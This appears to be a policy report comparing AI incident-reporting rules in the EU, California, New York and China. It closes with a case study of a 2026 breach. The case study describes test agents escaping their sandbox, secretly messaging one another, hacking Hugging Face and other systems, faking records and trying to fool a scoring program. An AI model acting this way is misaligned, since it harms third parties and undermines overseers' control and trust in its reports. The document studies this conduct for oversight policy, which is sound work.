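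The EU Code of Practice goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which an intruder or the model itself copies the model's weights out of secure storage. They must report when they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused one of the listed harms, even without proof. These duties apply throughout a model's life, including its development.

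The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not require its own incident report, but it can require the company to reassess its safety framework or update its model report, and the AI Office receives the updated versions. Data on near misses may also appear in a report on a related serious incident. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss indirectly, after the company has concluded that the near miss undermines its earlier safety case.

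California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident". The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to, or changes to or removal of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
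4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis of the bill.

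Of the four triggers, only deception does not require actual harm. This trigger excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so developers don't have to report every time their own testers succeed. It also excludes open disobedience. Anthropic's test model submitted real visa forms without being told to, but nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that it tried to deceive the company.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same four triggers as California's law. Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Harm from a smaller model, however severe, is not a critical safety incident in either state. California encourages developers to report such cases but does not require it.

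| Rule | Near misses | Events in training or testing | Internal use | Model acts against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | The definition names no stage; the duty for high-risk systems covers those on the market | The definition does not mention it | Only if a listed harm follows |
| EU Code of Practice | No separate report, but may require an updated framework or model report | Yes, if a listed harm or breach follows | Yes, on the same condition | Only if a listed harm or breach follows |
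| California SB 53 | No, apart from some deception | Yes, if one of the four triggers applies; excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke | Yes; the report must state whether internal use was involved | Only with the required harm or deception |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |

The table relies on the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026.

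### Three invented events under each definition

If a man died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, and his family found messages from it encouraging him, the OECD would class this as a serious incident, since an indirect link to the death is enough. A company that follows the EU Code would have to report it once it suspected with reasonable likelihood that the model contributed. California and New York probably wouldn't require a report, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and a harmful conversation is not obviously a "loss of control", a term that neither law defines.

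**Theft of model weights.** Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model, and nobody has yet suffered physical harm. The EU Code requires a report because the theft itself is a serious cybersecurity breach. California and New York would require one only if the theft resulted in death or injury. By then the thieves might have had the model for months, and the developer might never learn that they had used it in an attack. Under the OECD's terms, the theft is at least a hazard and probably a serious one. It could also be an incident because of the developer's financial loss, although the wording fits awkwardly because the AI system was stolen and may have done nothing to cause that loss.

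**A model that leaves its test environment.** During a cybersecurity test, a model finds a gap in its isolated environment, reaches the internet and reads some public web pages before an engineer stops it. The OECD would call this a hazard. Under the EU Code, it is a near miss if a serious incident could have followed, and might lead to an updated model report. If the model had broken into another company's server, its developer might have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California and New York would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer in the way their laws describe.

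| Definition | Death linked to a chatbot | Theft of weights | Test model gets out, no damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (voluntary) | Serious incident | Hazard, possibly an incident | Hazard |
| EU AI Act with the Code | Report if the company suspects a link | Report | No incident report |
| California SB 53 | Probably no report | No report unless death or injury results | Normally no report |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably no report | No report unless death or injury results | Normally no report |

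The EU's AI Office would receive incident reports on the first two events, while the two American states would probably receive none. The OECD's format could record all three, but no one has to use it.

Companies sometimes report events when it is unclear to outsiders whether the law requires a report. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company may choose to file a report that might not be required rather than risk having to justify not filing one later.

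### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that a breach that does little damage can still reveal a serious safety failure. The weakness that let a test model reach the internet will still be there if the next model is more capable, and other developers may have the same weakness without knowing it.

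The events of summer 2026 support this. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's breach became known, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. News of one case made other companies look, and an earlier report of a harmless escape might have done the same before any agent entered another company's systems, although nobody can show that it would have.

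Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar case to other leaders on 28 October, when he proposed an international reporting pilot. He noted that businesses and governments that use AI also encounter near misses, which may not trigger existing reporting rules even though others could learn from them (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). A rule that applied only to developers would not cover some of these cases.

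Wong's model was aviation, where crashes are too rare to reveal most dangers in time. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally cannot use these accounts to punish the senders. The parallel with AI is imperfect, since a pilot can report a mistake without implicating the airline, whereas a frontier developer's report usually concerns its own product. Aviation also has decades of agreed procedures to judge a mistake against.

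### The case against

One objection to a broad definition is that it could turn thousands of test results into reports, because developers deliberately try to make their models misbehave in tests. Regulators might then overlook the few reports that matter. It is also unclear how to count incidents, since Anthropic's 20 visa applications could be one near miss or 20. Excluding behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as California does, would remove many of these reports. The definition would still cover a model that did something its testers had not planned for.

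The work of reporting is a lesser objection for the largest developers, because they need records of near misses anyway to fix their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour and published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" conduct, AsiaOne reports. Still, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, predicts that even the current EU duty will demand significant effort, new processes and cultural change. The burden would be heavier for a small company that builds on someone else's model.

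A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for problems. Under SB 53, the duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents closely will have more to report than a careless rival. This problem affects all incident reporting, but it is worse for near misses because the only evidence may be in the developer's logs, whereas a death or a stolen database leaves a victim who may complain. The EU Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. GovAI proposes trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, along with rules on what data they must preserve.

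The last objection is that the line would be vague. DLA Piper notes that companies criticise the AI Act's definition because many of its terms are undefined or unclear. A near-miss rule would also require developers to estimate what might have happened, and they have an interest in underestimating the harm. Lawmakers could reduce the guesswork by listing observable events, such as a model accessing an outside system without permission or weights leaving secure storage. Such a list would miss unfamiliar dangers, so regulators would still need a voluntary channel for reporting them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

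### Severity scales

If authorities accept reports of near misses, they need a way to rank them. The usual model is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident such as Chernobyl. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

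INES is useful for rating near misses because officials consider how many layers of protection failed, as well as the event's effects on people and the environment and the state of the barriers that contain radiation. An event that releases no radiation can still reach level 3 if almost nothing remained to prevent an accident.

The OECD's closest counterpart to INES, the nuclear event scale, is the severity field in its AI incident reporting format, which offers hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. These categories rank harmless events by the harm that could plausibly have followed, which is hard to judge. An AI scale closer to INES would also count the safeguards that failed. A test model that an automatic monitor stopped within seconds would rank below one that operated across the internet until another company complained, even if neither did any damage. The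 developer's logs could help determine the rating if others could see them. National authorities rate their own events under INES, so a shared scale does not by itself prevent a country from playing down an accident.

### From harm to warning signs

Lawmakers have moved unevenly towards counting warning signs as reportable incidents. The OECD included near misses in its terminology in 2024, and in July 2025 the EU Code made them a reason to reassess a model. California moved in the opposite direction that year, when late amendments to SB 53 added a requirement of death or bodily injury to the reporting triggers for weight theft and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

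New York also narrowed its law. The National Law Review reported that an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. The governor signed the law in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the amended text, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A few months later, several AI agents escaped their test environments without causing death or injury.

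The federal government responded to these events in October. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer reports that federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. How much the agencies learn through the new process will depend on how "incident" is defined.

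The Paris Declaration of 9 November has the broadest wording of the recent international texts. In the Government of the Netherlands' copy, the signatories saw value in sharing information about serious incidents involving cybersecurity or the control of AI, and about "other material precursor signals of serious harm". They also saw value in aligning how they classify incidents. The theft of model weights or a test model's escape could qualify before anyone was hurt. A test result showing that a model had become much better at evading its monitors could also qualify, even though it is not an event in the ordinary sense. But the signatories did not define "material" or "precursor", and they did not promise to share any particular signal.

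## How reports reach the authorities

No international agreement on frontier AI has created an office to receive companies' incident reports. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch government, the signatories see value in "strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Seoul commitments leave companies wide discretion over what they tell their home governments, and the OECD's incident format is optional. Companies' legal duties to report incidents come from EU, national or state law. The most detailed procedure is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

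### The EU Code and the law behind it

The European Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code's Safety and Security Chapter sets out ten commitments for companies whose models carry systemic risk, the ninth of which covers serious incidents. Smaller companies may get simpler terms, including exemptions from some reporting.

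By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

Providers must report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal notes. The article gives no number of days, but the Code does. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has not automatically broken the Act either, because the AI Office would still have to show that the delay was undue. Meta, which has not signed the Code,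 has no fixed deadline, although the AI Office could reasonably use the Code's deadlines as a yardstick.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its power to impose fines also covers companies that ignore its requests or give misleading answers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

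In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers still come from the companies, and in an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

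### One report under the EU Code

Suppose in March 2027 an AI agent running on a company's frontier model stops obeying its operator, breaks into a European hospital's network and disables equipment. A patient dies, and the hospital restores its systems the next day.

The hospital would know about the attack first, but it might not know that an AI agent was responsible, or whose model the agent used. The Code therefore requires companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own logs. Companies must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report an incident to the company or to the authorities. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened its own channel for those businesses.

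Once the company is aware that its model was involved, it has a limited time to send a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

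The hospital attack involved both a cybersecurity breach and a death, so the company would have to file a report within five days. The two-day limit probably would not apply, because the disruption was reversible. The Code allows a later report in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define. A more serious weakness is that the deadline is counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report.

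In the first report, the company must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's role, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It must also state what it does not yet know. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. That month, Act legal listed the same four deadlines as the July text and noted that the template had no clear field for marking a report as initial, interim or final.

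The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company itself decides whether it has done this, at least at first. If resolving the incident takes a year, the final report will be late, but the AI Office will have received regular updates throughout.

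The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It adds a root cause analysis covering what the model produced, what inputs led to it, and which safeguards failed or were bypassed. It must also describe related patterns, which may include data on near misses. For the hospital attack, that could mean earlier cases in which the same model had ignored an order to stop. The company writes this analysis itself, and GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

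Companies must keep the records for at least five years. Samwald and colleagues explain in the Code that companies cannot reliably reconstruct an incident afterwards, because the relevant information is often scattered and may be overwritten before anyone notices a problem. Signatories must therefore track relevant information before anything goes wrong.

### The rules in California, New York and China

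The two American states require far less information. Under both the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's RAISE Act, a report has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The company may amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to under either law. California officials could therefore receive a few sentences about the hospital attack and no explanation of its cause unless someone asked for one. New York's office can make rules requiring more information after an incident.

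New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's deadline period can also start earlier, because it runs from when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion does not extend the deadline.

China's reporting duties come from its rules on content control and network security. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public must tell the authorities when they discover illegal content or users breaking the law. Separate cybersecurity rules, in effect since November 2025, give most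 network operators four hours to report an incident classed as "relatively major" or worse, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. The cybersecurity rules could require a report if an agent damaged its developer's network, but probably not if a model deceived its testers without harming any network or data.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's cybersecurity incident rules |
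|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | November 2025 |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Provincial cyberspace office, for most companies |
| First report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 4 hours for most companies |
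| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional | Optional, unless the office makes further rules | Final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | No public register of reports |
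| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Set by other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law |

For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €300 million, roughly 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Both state laws require every frontier developer to report, but their fines for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with less revenue that had trained a frontier model would have to report but would not face these fines if it failed to.

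### One event, several filings

Few companies would have to use all these channels at once, since the main American developers do not offer their models in mainland China. A large Chinese developer with customers in Europe and the United States is a more likely case. Suppose such a company made the model behind the hospital attack, and the agent also disrupted the company's own network in China badly enough to trigger the four-hour rule. The company learns this at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, while other patients are still in danger.

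| Deadline | Recipient | What the company files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 1 p.m. | Provincial cyberspace office in China | Notice of the damage to its network |
| 2 March, 9 a.m. | Police or another suitable authority | Warning of the danger to patients, under both state laws |
| 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's Department of Financial Services | Four-part report |
| 6 March | EU AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Initial report |
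| 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | Four-part report |
| 3 April, then at least every four weeks | EU AI Office and national authorities | Updates, until resolution |
| 30 days after dealing with the incident | Provincial cyberspace office in China | Final report |
| 60 days after resolution | EU AI Office and national authorities | Final report with the root cause |

The White House's October demand that developers immediately disclose incidents could add a federal recipient to this list.

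Most of these duties don't conflict, and the company could meet them all by working to the shortest deadline. But it would then have to write its first reports before it understood the event. In New York it would have to explain by 4 March why the event was a critical safety incident, which here means stating that its model was out of control and caused a death. Neither state law includes the EU Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although New York's preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. A cautious company might therefore give New York much less detail than it gives the EU.

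The conflict over evidence is sharper. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the logs of the hospital attack were on Chinese servers, and Beijing regarded the AI Office as such a body, the company might be unable to provide the inputs and outputs that the EU expects in a final report. The Code allows companies to redact reports to comply with EU law, but has no exception for other countries' laws.

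Within the United States, duplication is easier to remove. California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Some members of Congress want to go further with the FRONTIER Act, which would displace the reporting duties in both states and in Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary.

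### Reports from employees

Employees can tell the authorities about events that their company decided not to report. They may also know that managers cut short a safety test before a launch, or that a root cause analysis left out an earlier warning.

In the Paris Declaration, governments promised "secure and confidential channels" and protection from legal and professional retaliation for people who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. The promise covers employees and "other relevant stakeholders", which could include outside testers. The declaration does not specify who will run the channels or when they must open, and most signatories would need domestic law to make the protection effective.

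The EU already has such a channel in the AI Office's whistleblower tool. The EU's whistleblower directive and the national laws that implement it protect against retaliation. The Code describes in detail the kinds of retaliation that companies should avoid, from dismissal to a hostile workplace, but it adds less protection than this detail suggests, because it lists the absence of retaliation only as an example of a healthy attitude to risk.

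California's SB 53 is more specific and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require an incident, so an employee can report a danger that the company has no duty to disclose.

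If the company then punishes the employee, the employee only has to show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the disclosure each month on the investigation. Their directors and officers see the disclosures every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

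LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several limits to the California law. Its protections do not extend to outside organisations that evaluate models, even though staff there may be the first to see a dangerous result. The danger must also reach the law's catastrophic threshold, which excludes many serious harms. Employees outside the covered roles can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but that law is less helpful when a dangerous practice is legal. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, neither New York's RAISE Act nor the Seoul commitments include whistleblower protections.

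Employees' reports also have weaknesses. One person may see only part of an event, or misunderstand a decision made for good reasons. Anonymity is hard to protect when only five people worked on a test. Employees also can't report an incident that the company's monitoring missed. Their reports are therefore most useful when the authority can then demand records, as the AI Office now can.

### The dispute over confidentiality

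Supporters of confidential reporting make two arguments, the first of which is about security. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests on the ground that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. A report explaining how the agent got into the hospital would help other attackers until someone fixed the vulnerability.

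The second argument for secrecy is that companies will write more candidly if rivals, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers cannot read their reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes both secrecy and a shield from legal liability arising from participation in reporting. The state laws keep incident reports from the public but offer no such shield. New York's office must also consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company. A developer's lawyers would still have reason to word reports cautiously, so secrecy alone may bring less candour than its supporters expect.

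Very few people can learn from the reports. California will share them with legislators and the governor but not the public, and even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will get a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. There are so few frontier developers that hiding which company a summary describes might require leaving out most of the useful detail. Outsiders will also struggle to judge whether officials responded well. LawAI already finds it unclear what will happen after a company reports.

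Other developers also lose out when they don't hear about incidents. Under the EU Code, an incident or near miss involving a "similar model", which could be a competitor's, may also oblige a company to reassess its safety framework, but it can only do so if it knows about the event. The AI Office may pass on relevant information, which signatories must take into account. However, GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

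The information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum partly fills the gap. It is unclear how much members use it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement leaves out developers that have not joined and gives the public no information.

The case for secrecy is strongest in the first days after an incident, when the weakness is unfixed and the company's account may be wrong, and becomes much weaker once the company has fixed the problem. Authorities could borrow from the aviation scheme that Singapore's prime minister cited as a model, by keeping the first notice secret and publishing a short account of the cause after the final report.

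Publishing reports would not work for every incident. Some methods of bypassing safeguards may work on many companies' models and have no complete fix, so publishing them would help attackers more than developers. Officials could send those findings to the affected companies first, much as security researchers often warn a software maker before publishing a flaw.

New York's office could publish more under its existing powers. It may include in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, if doing so does not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

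## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and how it was investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The incident left a fuller public record of how reporting worked in practice than any other AI incident.

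### Who learned what, and when

Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a post OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July and later updated, and the technical report OpenAI released on 26 August. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports the European Commission's account, and *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

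| Date | Who learned | From whom | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Law enforcement, then the public | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had reached internal datasets and credentials; nobody knew which model it ran on |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 20 or 21 July | European Commission | OpenAI | The incident, shortly before it became public |
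| 21 July | Public | OpenAI | OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test |
| 28 July | Public | OpenAI | The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | Conference audience | OpenAI staff | Agents had been passing one another messages for months |
| 26 August | Public | OpenAI | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July |

Commission officials gave no date for OpenAI's notice. But OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July and went public the next day, which leaves a window of about a day for the notice.

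The two companies nearly missed the connection. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

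The technical report also describes earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the weakness and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents reached the internet again by another route, and on 11 July the attack on Hugging Face's main systems began.

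### Why no authority had to investigate

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Three of the law's four triggers require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and no one has reported any from the breach.

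The remaining trigger, a model's deception of its developer, is a closer call. Outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of their activity records. The exception for deception that a test provokes on purpose might not apply, since OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. But the deception probably did not show the required rise in catastrophic risk, because most of it seems to have targeted an automatic scoring program. Snow spoke more than two weeks before these findings came out. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

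OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation after a report. The Commission may still open its own inquiry. On 31 July, one of its officials said it would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". Its enforcement powers took effect only two days later, and the unit that would use them had 36 people, according to the news site TNW.

It is also uncertain how far the AI Act applied. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and The Next Web notes that the Act's reporting duty applies once a model is on the market. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the whole event fell outside the Act. OpenAI had also signed the EU Code, whose duties extend to models in development.

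### What the voluntary investigations found

OpenAI investigated with help from outside lawyers and retained the security company CrowdStrike to assist them. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Three of their researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to the extract of their report that beSpacific (2026) reproduced. They took no payment from OpenAI.

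*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's first account described models looking for test answers, but the transcripts showed that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring program worked, so that it would accept a cheat as a real solution. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs, although the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

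Investigators from outside OpenAI produced this detailed evidence about the agents' behaviour, but they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion spread, how well OpenAI investigated it, or whether the planned fixes were adequate. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, after the warnings in May and June. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff noticed before the attack and why they let testing continue.

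California's attorney general has announced an investigation that could cover those questions. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

The United Nations took up the case on 21 September through the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on the companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research. "Misalignment" here means that a model pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel found that AI failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. It made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

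Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. They have a point about emphasis, although the panel did name overlooked basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's emphasis on the model may also reflect the available evidence, because the only independent investigation it could use had excluded OpenAI's management from its scope.

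### Other incidents that came out in other ways

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had informed them before going public.

Australia waited much longer to be notified. An OpenAI agent got into its health statistics service in June, and OpenAI told the government on 10 September (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*). Prime Minister Albanese made the breach public 13 days later and complained about the delay of nearly three months (Fortune, 2026, *'Expressed my disappointment'*). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays inside the Australian government too.

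On 4 September, outside researchers exposed a third OpenAI case. They reported that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed its EU report on the wiki, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

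### Testing GovAI's seven recommendations

In its September brief, GovAI used the Hugging Face breach to argue for seven changes to incident reporting rules in the EU and American states. Some would have made much more difference to this case than others.

Mandatory reporting of **near misses** could have given officials the earliest warning. The clearest candidate for such a report is the agents' takeover of an internal server, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July. New York's future 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the main attack began. The EU Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have required one by 10 July, and California's 15-day limit by 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the earliest of these reports would have helped only if officials had reacted within days. A report on the events of late May would have left more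 time, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised those events as serious. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June might not have considered what they saw a near miss.

GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would have removed the doubt about whether they apply to unreleased models. The change would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI reported the breach to the EU anyway. It would have mattered more in the Australian case, which happened during internal training and evaluation, although a report to the EU or California would not automatically have reached the Australian government.

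**Independent investigations** of serious incidents and near misses would have added the most to what the public knows. An investigator with legal powers could have interviewed the on-call staff, read their messages from May and June, and tested whether the new safeguards worked. METR itself has urged independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, according to The Decoder. But an official inquiry with a wider scope would probably take longer than OpenAI and its invited investigators did, who published within about five weeks of the first disclosure. California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. These might have found weak procedures before the breach, but they would not have replaced an inquiry into the breach itself.

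More reliable **attribution of agents**, meaning ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, could have saved up to a week. Hugging Face knew it was dealing with an AI agent but not who was running it. If it had been able to call OpenAI when it detected the intrusion, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before 19 July, when its agents were still breaking into its own systems. But these agents used other people's credentials and relayed their traffic through outside services, so an identifying label that an agent could drop or hide would have been of little use.

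Rules on what data developers must preserve would have made the least difference here. OpenAI kept the storage of the compromised server on 5 July, and the investigators saw no successful tampering with the original source of the transcripts. Such rules would matter more if a developer deleted its logs or an inquiry began months after the event.

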